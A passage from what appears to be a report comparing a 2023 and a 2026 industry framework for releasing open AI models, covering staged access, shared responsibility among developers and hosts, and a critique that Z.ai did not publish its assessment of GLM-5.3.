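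| Advice for the most capable models | Start with staged or restricted access and consider opening them later | Publish, restrict or suspend, depending on the zone |
| Main responsibility | The developer | The developer, together with hosting platforms and companies that adapt or use the model |
| Who enforces it | Nobody | Nobody |

The Partnership had already moved towards shared responsibility in July 2024, with separate advice for the companies that adapt, host and build on open models. The 2026 framework is more permissive than the 2023 guidance in that a frontier model that passes the tests can go straight to full release. It is also stricter, because a few months of uneventful restricted access is no longer enough evidence. The developer must show that the risk would remain acceptable even if people removed the safeguards.

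Tse and colleagues cite the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example but do not say which zone the model was in before or after its two weeks with selected partners. The framework would be more persuasive if Z.ai had published that assessment, including how the model performed without its safeguards.
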